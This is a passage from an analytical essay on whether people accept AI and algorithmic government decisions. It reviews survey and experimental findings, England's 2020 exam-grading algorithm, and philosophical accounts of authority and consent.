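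The policy area mattered most for whether people found a proposal acceptable and fair, while accuracy mattered most for whether they thought it efficient. Accuracy therefore doesn't seem to substitute for the other features. But these effects are averaged across many combinations of features, including both accurate and inaccurate algorithms, so they can't show whether people would still want a hearing if the algorithm almost never made mistakes.

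German respondents put little weight on some other procedures. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two conjoint studies of algorithms in policing and health care, with more than 3,000 participants from representative samples. Participants were willing to give up transparency, and the involvement of affected groups in designing the algorithm, in exchange for small gains in effectiveness.

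The two findings may be compatible, because the procedures differ. A hearing helps the person whose benefits are at stake, whereas a committee that helped design the algorithm years earlier may seem remote. People can also value transparency and still give it up for fewer crimes or better treatment. But the German results are evidence against the idea that people insist on every procedure whatever the algorithm achieves. Tomas, who cares more about published rules than about tax rates, may be unusual.

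Explanations have an especially large effect on how people see automated decisions. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 Germans three official letters, addressed to a mother seeking a bilingual daycare place, an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Each application had the same outcome in both versions.

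The researchers also varied the reasons given in the letters. Some letters gave none, some only referred to the "applicable regulations", and some described the general criteria. The rest also applied those criteria to the individual. For example, the mother might read that the centres she had chosen were full, or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further from home.

Without individual reasons, human decisions scored at least 0.47 points higher for fairness than automated ones on a seven-point scale. With them, the gap fell to about 0.2. The size of the gap also depended on the kind of decision:

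| Application | Gap with no reason | Gap when the letter gave the cause | Gap when it said what would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daycare place | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Asylum seeker's move | Over 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Master's degree | Over 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With individual reasons, the remaining gap between human and automated decisions was statistically significant only for daycare. Reasons made human decisions seem fairer too, but they helped automated ones more. Henning and Langenbach estimate that an automated letter with an individual reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human-signed letter without one, which suggests that people don't value a human decision-maker above everything else.

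Even the phrase about applicable regulations raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although it gave the applicant no information. Only reasons specific to the case narrowed the gap between humans and machines, which suggests that people doubt whether an automated system has considered the individual at all.

These participants judged letters to strangers about routine administrative decisions, where an applicant could at least check the reason given. An AI that set tax rates could explain its choice to everyone, but people who disagreed about what taxation is for might not find the explanation convincing.

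### Is human control a form of insurance?

Someone with no objection to machines may still insist on a human veto. In the tax example, a voter whose favourite policy is 5 and whose v is zero might expect the AI to choose 5 nine times out of ten and 10 the other time. A policy of 10 would mean a loss of 25, so the average loss is 2.5. If parliament blocked a policy of 10 and kept the current policy of 6, the average loss would fall to 0.1. This voter would tell a pollster that humans must have the final say, but only because of what the AI might decide.

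Governments often justify human oversight in a similar way. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes oversight rules as an attempt to keep an algorithm's accuracy and consistency while protecting people from its mistakes and its inflexibility in unusual cases. It also cites evidence that people find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Greater accuracy would make protection from mistakes less necessary, but people might find the evaluation just as dehumanising.

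Researchers can look for insurance by asking people how accurate they expect a decision to be. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, did this with 1,598 American online workers. Each of them read about one arrangement for making decisions, applied to police patrols, school admissions and where to settle refugees. The researchers didn't reveal the outcome of any case. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales:

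| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who always does their own analysis as well as seeing the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone, with no human able to override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought decisions would be most accurate if a human and an algorithm both analysed each case, and this explained much of why they saw that arrangement as fairer than a human deciding alone. So people seem to want human involvement partly to guard against mistakes.

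Expected accuracy did not explain why the algorithm alone scored lowest. People expected it to be about as accurate as a human alone, with no statistically significant difference, but still considered it less fair. The fairness gap stayed roughly the same when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for expected accuracy. People's preferences between the arrangements also didn't seem to depend on whether the decision would affect them personally or the general public, which suggests that they weren't just protecting themselves.

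This is the best evidence that some of the demand for human control is not insurance, but the accuracy question covered only the estimate behind each decision, such as the risk of violent crime in an area, not the decision itself. Someone could trust an algorithm to predict crime and still expect it to make worse decisions than an officer about where to send patrols. People might also want a human who can show mercy or make an exception, which is insurance against harshness rather than inaccuracy.

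On the other hand, the study may exaggerate the role of insurance, because it measured expected accuracy instead of assigning it at random. People who liked an arrangement for other reasons may have assumed that it was accurate. The differences were also modest, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint for fairness.

A better test would randomly vary both the AI's stated error rate and whether a human oversees it. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, an overseer corrects a share q of those mistakes without adding any, and each mistake lowers support by c points. Oversight then raises support by pqc + w points, where w is the value people place on human control for its own sake. As p approaches zero, the increase approaches w.

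For example, let q be one half and c be 100. Oversight would be worth 15 + w if the AI were wrong 30 per cent of the time, and 1 + w if it were wrong 2 per cent of the time. If oversight added 20 points of support in the first case and 6 in the second, w would be 5. If it added 15 points and 1 point, w would be 0, and people would want oversight only as insurance against the AI's errors.

Existing experiments haven't fully carried out this test. Waldman and Martin stated the error rate and found that oversight still made a large difference, but the AI in their cases was wrong at least a tenth of the time, so people could still have wanted oversight as protection against errors. In IE University's survey, Europeans rejected a flawless AI boss, which suggests a large w, but only if they believed the AI was flawless and feel the same about governments.

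Revealing the decision also removes the need for insurance. Henning and Langenbach's participants already knew what had happened to each applicant, so a human could no longer prevent a bad result. They still rated automated decisions as less fair. Some may have suspected that a human would have decided differently, and a letter explaining that every place was full would have made that suspicion less likely. The gap may therefore have shrunk because people wanted evidence that the decision was right, or because they wanted the authority to treat the applicant as a person, since individual reasons serve both purposes.

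Neither design addresses Vera's kind of insurance, which is against accurate but unwelcome decisions. Researchers could test for it by varying who holds the veto. A Democrat who wants a human veto over an AI's interest-rate decisions as insurance should stop wanting it if a Republican appointee would hold it. Someone who believes that humans must control such decisions should want the veto whoever holds it.

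If AI improves and people come to trust it, those who want oversight as insurance against mistakes should accept less of it, while those who want it on principle should still demand as much. In Switzerland, demand for human control has risen as AI has advanced. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares representative surveys of about 1,500 people each from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The share who wanted only humans to make decisions rose from 18 to 26 per cent, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

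These figures don't rule out insurance as an explanation, because better AI doesn't necessarily make people feel safer. Using a chatbot may have shown some people how often it was wrong. Others may have seen no reason to insure against an AI making important decisions until they began to take that possibility seriously.

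## Does support last after an AI makes unwelcome decisions?

A government algorithm can lose its authority within days of disappointing large numbers of people, as one did in England in August 2020. Experiments have found milder reactions, but they involved less important decisions, which each participant faced alone. No published study seems to have tracked people who gave an AI political power and then lived under decisions they disliked, so the evidence gives only a rough idea of how long support for an AI government would last.

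### Choosing an algorithm, then judging its decisions

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan 2024, in the journal *Public Choice*) reports an online experiment with 212 people, nearly all students. Participants earned tokens, worth real money, from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence-test puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. The researchers paired the participants, showed them what each had earned, and asked each whether a human or an algorithm should divide the tokens between them. If the two disagreed, the choice was made at random.

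The human was another participant, who was paid a flat fee and told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm imitated the judgements of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76 per cent of them had left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 per cent.

Participants chose the algorithm about 64 per cent of the time. After choosing for six different pairings, they learned what had happened to their tokens and rated each decision on seven-point scales. These are the estimated effects on their ratings:

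| | Happiness with the decision | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed no consistent principle | −0.78 | −1.38 |
| The participant lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| A human made the decision | +0.25 | +0.24 |

Although people chose the algorithm most of the time, they rated its decisions about a quarter of a point lower than comparable human decisions. Getting the decision-maker they had chosen made no detectable difference to their ratings. A government therefore couldn't count on people to like an AI's decisions just because they had voted for the AI.

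Chugunova and Luhan expected people to choose the algorithm when they feared a biased human. People often favour those who share even a trivial taste, so to test this, the researchers told some participants which of two paintings their partner and the human decision-maker preferred. This information did not change how often participants chose the algorithm, but it lowered their ratings of the decisions by about a third of a point. The risk of bias seems to have bothered people more when they saw the results than when they were choosing.

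People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose a human decision-maker. They may have hoped a person would respect what they had earned. But their choices did not depend on how many common fairness principles would have cost them tokens, so they don't seem to have worked out which decision-maker would pay them more.

Consistency mattered most when people rated the decisions. They hardly minded a principle that differed from their own, such as sharing everything equally, if the decision-maker applied it to every kind of token. The algorithm made a separate random draw for each kind, so 13 per cent of its decisions followed no consistent principle, compared with 3 per cent of the humans' decisions. By the estimates in the table, this would have lowered the algorithm's average fairness rating by another 0.14 points, which a better program could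 avoid.

There is little sign that people blamed the algorithm more than a human for taking their tokens. In one analysis, the humans' advantage disappeared when participants lost tokens, but this did not recur in a larger analysis that included people who were given no choice of decision-maker. The humans' overall advantage was also smaller in the larger analysis, at 0.17 points for happiness and 0.12 for fairness, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

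Participants could not choose again after seeing the results. Someone who likes an algorithm's decisions slightly less than a human's may still want the algorithm next time, perhaps because it is quicker or because they dislike depending on a stranger. The experiment therefore shows that people can choose an algorithm and still be dissatisfied with it, but it doesn't show that they would then take its power away.

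### Rejection by an algorithmic boss

One bad result from an algorithm doesn't necessarily turn people against AI in government. A field experiment summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* tested this on Mechanical Turk workers. In February 2023, the researchers asked them whether algorithms should replace humans in public decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. Most opposed this, particularly for punishments.

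A few days later, the workers learned whether they had got a task that paid $3 or one that paid $1. Some read that an algorithm had assessed their suitability for the better-paid task, and others that a named employee had done so. In fact, the researchers assigned the tasks at random, and both involved the same work.

Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into it. Several days later, 1,502 of the workers answered a final survey that appeared to be for a different employer. Those who had had an algorithmic boss were no more or less supportive of government algorithms than those who had had a human one, whether or not the algorithm had given them the task they wanted. The researchers found no effect immediately after the task either.

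The comments the workers read had more influence. Some workers rated experts' comments about AI, while others rated comments about fashion. Workers who read mostly favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who read mostly unfavourable comments about AI were 8 points less likely to support this. Even workers who were sceptical at first became more favourable after reading about AI's benefits. The comments had little effect on opinions about using AI in parole decisions, where opposition was strongest.

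Yotam Margalit, one of the researchers, told King's College London that the findings offered a chance to build a broad coalition on AI policy, but "perhaps only a temporary one". If parties take opposing positions on AI, people may become less willing to change their minds.

The finding that personal experience had no effect is weak evidence that an AI government could survive unpopular decisions. To change their views, the workers would have had to draw a conclusion about parole boards from losing a $2 bonus. A taxpayer angry about an AI's tax rise would be deciding whether to keep supporting the same AI that raised the tax. Asking rejected workers whether the algorithm should keep allocating tasks would have been more informative. Most workers had also opposed government algorithms from the start, so there was little support to lose.

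### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19. Students in England still needed grades for their A-levels, the qualifications that universities use to select many of their students. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the exam regulator Ofqual explains how it tried to provide these grades.

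Teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Their estimates would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent. Ofqual wanted grades to keep their value, and it didn't want students with cautious teachers to lose out to those with generous ones.

Its algorithm predicted how many students at a school would get each grade in a subject, based on the school's past results and how well the current students had done in earlier exams. Students then received grades largely according to their rank. If the algorithm predicted that two students in a class of 20 would get an A or better, the student ranked third would get a B, even if the teacher had estimated an A. Where a school had few current and past students in a subject, the algorithm relied more on the teachers' estimates, because no statistical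 model can reliably predict results for very small groups.

The algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of teachers' A-level estimates, according to the education magazine Tes. More than 96 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the estimate, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. The method put strong students at schools with weak past results at particular risk. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that reductions were similar in size for richer and poorer students overall, though richer students lost more at grades A and A* and poorer students at lower grades.

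Students as a group got better results than in 2019, with grades of A and above rising by 2.4 per cent. People seem to have compared the results with teachers' estimates rather than with normal exam results. An AI government could face the same problem if people expected too much of it, because even decisions that improved on its predecessors' could seem like losses.

Students received their results on 13 August. The Independent reported that Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said there would be "no U-turns". On 17 August the authorities abandoned the algorithm's grade reductions, and Williamson and the chair of Ofqual apologised.

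Some people objected to the grading method before they knew the results. The Sutton Trust's *A Level Results Polling 2020* (2020) found that in April, 72 per cent of university applicants thought the new system was less fair than in a normal year, while 43 per cent expected it to harm their own results. At least 29 per cent therefore thought it was less fair without expecting it to harm them. Three days before the results came out, *A-Levels 2020* (2020), from the higher education think tank HEPI, criticised the approach for judging students on the merits of earlier students at their school.

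But these objections did not stop the algorithm, while the results led officials to drop it within four days. The solution also suggests that the results mattered. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. If the method had been the only problem, nobody should have kept the algorithm's grade. However, the solution is better evidence of what officials thought would end the protests than of what the protesters wanted. It would also have been hard to defend taking good grades away from students who had done nothing wrong.

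Opinion polls don't settle the question. Walker (2020), in *How much has the A-level debacle damaged the Conservatives?*, reports that three quarters of Britons told YouGov the government had handled the matter badly, but they could have been objecting to the grades, the formula or the change of policy. In a Twitter poll by Tes, about two thirds of 1,225 respondents who worked in schools wanted Ofqual to drop the algorithm. But they had chosen to take part, and dropping it would restore their own profession's judgements.

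The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* that people were unhappy with both the calculation and its effect on students' lives. It also identified a belief that combined these objections, that the method had put poorer students at a disadvantage. This belief was a key cause of the anger, even though the regulators' analyses showed that gaps between groups had not widened. For many students, the two objections were inseparable because their grades had been lowered on the basis of other people's past results.

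When exam regulators checked in advance whether the public would accept their approach, they concentrated on how grades would be calculated rather than how individuals would be affected. That wasn't enough, because many people can approve of a rule in the abstract and change their minds when they see whom it hurts.

The backlash also affected attitudes to other algorithms. When Williamson announced the arrangements for 2021, he promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid useful statistical models for fear of another backlash. On Mechanical Turk, by contrast, a bad experience with one algorithm did not affect people's views of others. The students had much more at stake, and they could compare grades and complain together on the same day. They also had a more attractive human alternative, and fewer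 of them would have wanted to return to teachers' judgement if teachers had been stricter than the algorithm.

### Can a better process produce losers' consent?

If an AI loses support when it makes unwelcome decisions, a government might try to limit the loss by showing people how others reached a different view. In one experiment by Fulay, participants voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage and a rule that companies should strongly prioritise hiring domestically, and each time saw a simulated majority vote the other way. The experiment separately measured the effects of an AI interview and of seeing other people's experiences.

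Before voting, about half of the participants had talked to the AI for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw the display, where they could read about people who had given interviews and listen to recordings of them. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of having each feature alone compared with having neither.

| | Display | Interview |
|---|---|---|
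| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | No clear effect |
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 | No clear effect |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The display increased trust about twice as much as it increased willingness to abide by the decision. The effect on willingness would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, but it is uncertain (p = 0.06) and could be close to zero. Similarly, in studies of human decisions, people who lose can consider the process fairer without becoming much more willing to accept the result.

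Letting people speak in an interview did not make them more accepting, and it may have weakened the display's benefits. Among people who had done the interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay suggests that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If so, a government that consulted everyone before its AI decided could make the losers more disappointed, unless it also showed them why they had lost.

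Participants who had neither feature saw only a proposal and a result, and one of them doubted whether the other voters were real. Part of the display's effect may therefore come from giving people any information at all. In a follow-up interview, another participant said that when a vote went their way, "they must have listened", but that they wouldn't feel heard if the vote failed.

Participants in the follow-up interviews were comfortable with an AI that collected and presented opinions but did not want one to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high. People might therefore find an unwelcome decision harder to accept from an AI than from other citizens who used an AI's help.

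### What would count as lasting support?

Support that survives one unwelcome decision may still depend entirely on policy. Take the voter at 4 in the tax example, who prefers an AI expected to choose 5 on average to a government expected to choose 7. Suppose this voter is 95 per cent sure about the AI but allows a 5 per cent chance that its average is really 8. An AI that averages 5 would choose 7 in one year out of ten, and an AI that averages 8 would do so every other year. With the same variances and the same dislike of AI rule as before, the voter's calculations are as follows:

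| | Confidence that the AI averages 5 | Expected loss under the AI | Expected loss under the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any decision | 95% | 7.8 | 13 |
| After the AI chooses 7 once | 79% | 10.1 | 13 |
| After the AI chooses 7 twice | 43% | 15.5 | 13 |

The voter treats the first high rate as bad luck and still backs the AI. After the second, the voter wants the government back. A researcher who stopped after one year might report that support had lasted, although the voter had cared about policy all along. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that someone like Tomas cares about policy, when he abandoned the AI after a few one-sided decisions because he suspected tampering.

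To test whether support lasts, researchers would need to question the same people before the AI took power and after it had made several decisions, including repeated ones against them. A comparison group would have to receive the same decisions from humans, since people may tire of any government. Participants would also need a real opportunity to take the AI's power away, because obeying an AI doesn't show that they want to keep it. A taxpayer may pay a higher rate and still vote to abolish the AI at the next election. Support would have lasted in a meaningful sense if people who had come to expect further unwelcome decisions still voted to keep the AI over a government closer to their own views.

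None of the existing studies comes close to this. Chugunova and Luhan's participants earned an average of €8.72, the Mechanical Turk workers could lose $2, and Fulay's participants lost votes that had no consequences. The exam algorithm exercised real public power, but only to carry out a policy that humans had set. It was also less sophisticated than the systems people now imagine governing them, and it did not learn or choose its own aims.

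Ministers could drop the algorithm in four days because they had kept control of it. An AI that officials could not easily remove might stay in power after most people had turned against it, much as the Supreme Court kept its powers when Democrats lost faith in it after *Dobbs*. The AI's survival would then be poor evidence that people still supported it.

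## Does support that depends on the decisions count as accepting authority?

People can choose an AI for the decisions they expect and still accept its authority, provided they then comply with the decisions they actually get. People who judge each decision before complying haven't accepted its authority. Those who accept it may still not have consented to it, and even if they did, their consent would not normally bind a neighbour who refused.

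### The argument from content-independence

According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, someone who gives a command intends it as a reason for acting "independently of the nature or character of the actions to be done". Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, defined content-independent reasons in a similar way. Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* quotes both and illustrates the idea with a parent who tells a child to go to bed. The child would also have to obey if the parent said "Eat your peas", but not if a stranger said "Go to bed". The obligation therefore comes from who gave the order rather than what it says, though other reasons can still outweigh it.

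This idea supports an argument against counting content-dependent support as acceptance of authority:

1. To accept an authority is to treat its directives as reasons to comply because they come from that authority, whatever they require.
2. Someone who will comply only with decisions they like treats the content of the decisions as the reason.
3. When they like a decision, they were already willing to do what it says. When they dislike it, they refuse.
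4. People need an authority mainly when they disagree about what to do, and then some of them are bound to dislike the decision.
5. Such a person's support therefore gives the authority no power to bind them in the cases where people need it.

Suppose an AI makes ten tax decisions and each taxpayer likes eight of them. If people complied only with the decisions they liked, an average of 20 per cent would refuse to comply with each one, even though everyone liked most of the decisions.

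This kind of support can do slightly more than the argument implies. If everyone would be happy with any filing deadline between January and April, an AI could usefully pick one. Tax rates are different, because few people would be happy with whatever rate it picked.

"Whatever they require" also needs a limit. Adams argues that if the United States repealed its constitutional ban on slavery, laws supporting slavery would not bind anyone. Although the content of the laws seems to matter here, Adams replies that such a law would show the government's judgement to be so bad that it would lose all its authority, and its later laws would not bind people either. Similarly, patients can't assess most medical decisions, but they can reject the authority of a doctor who has negligently killed someone. Ordinary mistakes don't have this effect, because an authority whose mistakes never bound anyone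 would be useless. Adams's reply assumes that authority depends on good judgement, so people who base authority on something else need a different explanation.

The argument is weak at its second step, which doesn't describe everyone whose support depends on what the AI decides. Vera's hope of tax cuts determines whom she wants in charge, but not whether she would pay a higher tax bill if the AI set one.

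### Choosing an arbitrator for the expected ruling

Raz's example of an arbitrator shows why this matters. Two people ask an arbitrator to settle their dispute. The arbitrator should weigh the reasons on both sides, but after the ruling the parties should act on it rather than on their own view of those reasons. An authority thus stands "between people and the right reasons that apply to them", as Raz puts it (quoted in Himma, *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*).

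Suppose a builder and a client disagree about a bill. The builder agrees to an arbitrator only because she sided with builders in nine of her last ten cases, but she rules for the client. The builder still has to accept the ruling. If rulings bound only the people who wanted them, arbitration could not settle disputes. Someone can therefore choose an authority because of the decisions they expect from it and still have a reason to obey it that doesn't depend on what it decides.

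Raz also imagined telling the parties only that the arbitrator had made the one correct decision. As the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2007) explains, Raz thought this would not help them. He concluded that people must be able to identify a decision without going back to the considerations it was supposed to settle. A promise to obey the tax AI "whenever it sets the right rate" fails this test, because people who disagree about the right rate will also disagree about when to obey.

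The blog disputes Raz's general conclusion, which seems too strong. A tax law can fix the rate but leave people to judge which business expenses are reasonable. But someone who will accept the AI's rate only if it is fair is still not accepting its authority, because they would be reopening the whole question the AI was meant to settle.

The arbitrator is an imperfect model for an AI government. Both parties agreed to the arbitrator, who settles one dispute and then has no more power over them. A tax AI would have power for years over many people who never agreed to it. The example shows that someone like Vera could accept an AI's authority, but a pollster who records her support doesn't know whether she has accepted it.

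### Three supporters and one tax rise

Three voters, Marta, Jonas and Leila, all back the tax AI because they expect it to cut taxes:

- Marta decides case by case. She will comply with each decision if she agrees with it.
- Jonas will accept any decision within stated limits. The top rate must not exceed 50 per cent, and the AI must not tax income from past years.
- Leila chose the AI for its expected record and then committed herself to accepting its decisions for five years.

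Jonas and Leila have each signed a public agreement with other citizens, because a private resolution would not bind them to anyone. In its first year, the AI raises the top tax rate from 40 to 45 per cent, which adds €900 to each of the three voters' bills. The table shows whether their support obliges them to pay, and how the answer would differ if the AI had made a different decision.

| The AI's decision | Marta | Jonas | Leila |
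|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the top rate to 35% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raises it to 45% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raises it to 55% | No | No | Yes |
| Doubles all rates for members of one religion | No | No | No |

Marta would happily pay the 35 per cent rate, but she would be doing what she wanted anyway. At 45 per cent, she may still have to pay, but for reasons unrelated to her support, such as hospitals needing the money. She may also have a duty not to interfere with the system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from a duty to obey. For example, foreign governments should not interfere with a legitimate state's activities, but they don't have to obey its laws. Similarly, Marta could be wrong to sabotage the AI's computers even if she had no duty to follow its decisions.

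Jonas owes the extra €900, although he would never have backed an AI that he expected to charge it. His limits refer to the content of decisions, but within them he has just as much reason to pay a rate he dislikes as one he likes. He can also check whether a rate is within his limits without deciding whether it is a good one. If his limit had been "no higher than is fair", he would be deciding case by case, like Marta. A limit of 40 per cent would be easy to check, but it would leave the AI with no authority to raise his top rate.

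Like the disappointed builder, Leila owes the money. She can say that the AI has made a mistake, campaign against it and vote to replace it when the five years are up, while still accepting its authority until then.

### Specific and diffuse support

The political scientist David Easton introduced the distinction between specific support, for current decisions, and diffuse support, for the system behind them. Song's *Legitimacy as Affirmation* quotes his description of diffuse support as a "reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. Easton thought diffuse support was most stable when people believed that accepting the system was morally right.

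Marta's support is specific, and Tomas, who likes the AI's published rules, has the beginnings of diffuse support. But Easton was describing attitudes, and Jonas and Leila have made commitments. Leila would still owe the AI compliance for the rest of the five years even if she came to hate it, whereas Tomas could admire it without having promised anything.

Specific support can make a new AI popular quickly, but it falls when decisions disappoint people. Easton argued that no system could last if it had to rely largely on satisfaction with its decisions. Diffuse support helps a government survive unpopular decisions and gives it time to recover from bad ones.

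Human governments have an advantage here, because voters can remove the people in office without abolishing the office. Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, asked whether Americans after Watergate were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents, a change that could be "traumatic for a system". If a single AI held power indefinitely, people could not reject the office-holder without rejecting the system. A government could reduce this risk by creating a permanent tax authority and letting voters replace the AI that runs it.

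Researchers disagree about how separate the two types are. Easton cites work on legislatures that found the two "not strongly related". *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation*, which surveyed the same West Germans twice between 1974 and 1976, tested the idea that people acquire support for the system early in life and rarely change it as adults. It found no evidence for this, and support for the system instead responded to how satisfied people were with its performance. However, two surveys over two years can't show what happens over a lifetime. Democrats' lasting loss of faith in the US Supreme Court after *Dobbs* also fits the finding that support responds to performance.

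Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure support. Easton notes that one study of the Supreme Court measured diffuse support by asking whether the Court was impartial and competent, which another researcher's definition would treat as a kind of specific support. A survey that asked whether a tax AI was competent would have the same problem. Irena, who wants accurate decisions, might say yes for years and then turn against the AI after a run of bad forecasts.

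### Does support amount to consent?

If supporting an AI were a way of consenting to its rule, supporters would owe it obedience even if they had never signed anything. The philosopher A. John Simmons denies that support has this effect. His *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) defines consent as deliberately giving someone a right to act where normally only you may act, which also obliges you not to interfere when they use that right. Approval is an attitude and creates neither the right nor the obligation. An outlaw who once consented to a government therefore remains bound however much he despises it. Someone who adores a government but has never consented to it owes it nothing on that ground, and telling a pollster that an AI should run the country is likewise not consent.

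Voting for AI rule in a referendum comes closer to accepting authority. Simmons thinks that voting is not normally consent, because most voters don't intend to consent to anything. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (2017), the philosopher Michael Davis replies that people expressly consent when they seek the right to vote.

Raz's definition of consent is also less demanding than Simmons's. According to the notes in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, a person consents by doing something in the belief that it will change what others may or must do, and that it will do so because of that belief. Observers must also understand the act that way. The person need not aim to take on an obligation. For example, people who enter a park after reading that visitors must follow certain rules usually just want to enjoy the park. If a ballot paper said that voting Yes meant agreeing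 to accept the AI's decisions for five years, a Yes vote could be consent on this definition, even from someone who only wanted lower taxes. An ordinary ballot paper gives no such notice.

Song argues that support can create obligations without being consent. States by their nature make and enforce laws, so a person who affirms a state affirms its right to rule and can't consistently resist it. Supporting a charity is different, because charities don't claim authority over their supporters. Song adds that surveys in the United States have typically found diffuse support above 90 per cent, so most Americans would have political obligations on this theory.

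Song's theory would not help much with Vera, because it requires a moral conviction that the system itself is right, and expecting a tax cut isn't one. Tomas could qualify, but Song also allows people to withdraw their affirmation at any time, which ends the obligation. If Tomas lost his conviction on the day of an unwelcome decision, he would owe nothing, whereas Leila would have to keep her agreement. It is also unclear what people are affirming when they support an unspecified AI in an opinion poll, whereas they know roughly what a state is and does.

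### When consent is mistaken, out of date or permanent

Leila expected tax cuts and got a tax rise, but this mistake doesn't cancel her consent. She agreed to accept whatever rates the AI set, and she knew her forecast might be wrong. Her consent would be void if the government had lied about the terms, for example by hiding that ministers could change the AI's decisions. Simmons says that people must consent knowingly and voluntarily.

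Consent is harder to judge when voters deceive themselves. He and colleagues' experiments suggest that voters might wrongly assume the AI shares their views on tax. Nobody else would have deceived them, but many would have agreed to something they didn't expect. Their consent probably still binds them if the terms were clear and they could have studied the AI's past decisions. It would be much weaker if officials knew about the mistake and encouraged it.

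People's consent to one AI may not cover its replacement. On Simmons's account of consent theory, consent protects a government from complaint only while the government stays within the agreed terms. If Leila consented to one model and its developer replaces it with another that has different political leanings, the new model lacks authority over her, like the stranger who tells the child to go to bed. The agreement could instead cover whichever model the tax authority uses, just as people accept the authority of future finance ministers. Leila would then be accepting the judgement of whoever chooses the models, and that person or company might have more power over her taxes than the AI does.

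Consent that nobody can withdraw is the most serious case. Some classic consent theorists limited what a person can give away. Hobbes held that people can't give up the right to resist someone who is trying to kill them, and Locke held that they can't submit to another's arbitrary power. On Locke's view, even willing citizens could not give an AI unlimited power over them. Simmons finds such limits hard to reconcile with respect for people's choices. For example, someone might reasonably sell the right of self-defence to their best friend for $100, knowing the friend would never use it against them.

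A supporter of permanent AI rule could use the same reasoning about an AI that they trusted completely. But the seller in the example knows the friend's character well and risks only their own life. On Adams's account, the AI would lose its authority if it later became monstrous. It would still have its power, though, so people might be unable to disobey it even if they were morally free to.

Permanent rule would also extend to people who had never agreed to it. Simmons rejects the idea that a first generation's agreement can bind later ones, because people who don't yet exist can't have authorised anyone to agree for them. Later generations might seem to consent by not objecting. Silence can indeed be consent, as when a chairman proposes moving a board meeting, asks for objections and hears none. Simmons sets five conditions for this:

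- People know that their consent is at issue.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how.
- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting doesn't cost them dearly.

An AI that assessed individual tax bills could meet these conditions. The tax office could write to each person and explain that the AI will assess their bill unless they ask for a human official, free of charge, by 1 March. An AI that set tax rates could not offer this choice, because everyone has to live under the same rates and could refuse them only by emigrating.

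In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens arguing that anyone who stays has agreed to obey, since they could have left with their property. David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Joseph Tussman, a later defender of consent theory, objected that an unpleasant alternative doesn't make a choice involuntary. Simmons accepts that staying might be voluntary but doubts that it is consent, because people who leave a country lose their home, family and friends.

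### Why a majority can't consent for everyone

Suppose 60 per cent of voters choose AI rule in a referendum that clearly states what a Yes vote means. The Yes voters may have consented, but the other 40 per cent have expressly refused. Simmons points out that allowing a majority to bind them anyway would contradict consent theory's main claim, that only people's own consent can put them under a government. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau tried to avoid this problem by supposing that everyone had first agreed to form a political community and accept majority decisions. But few people alive today have made such an agreement, apart from naturalised citizens who have sworn to obey the law.

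This objection also applies to elected human governments. Simmons accepts that consent binds very few citizens of most modern states. *Obligation, political* (Simmons, 2019) describes two responses. Some philosophers conclude that most people have no political obligations, even in decent states. Others look for obligations that don't depend on consent, such as those based on the benefits people receive or the quality of their institutions.

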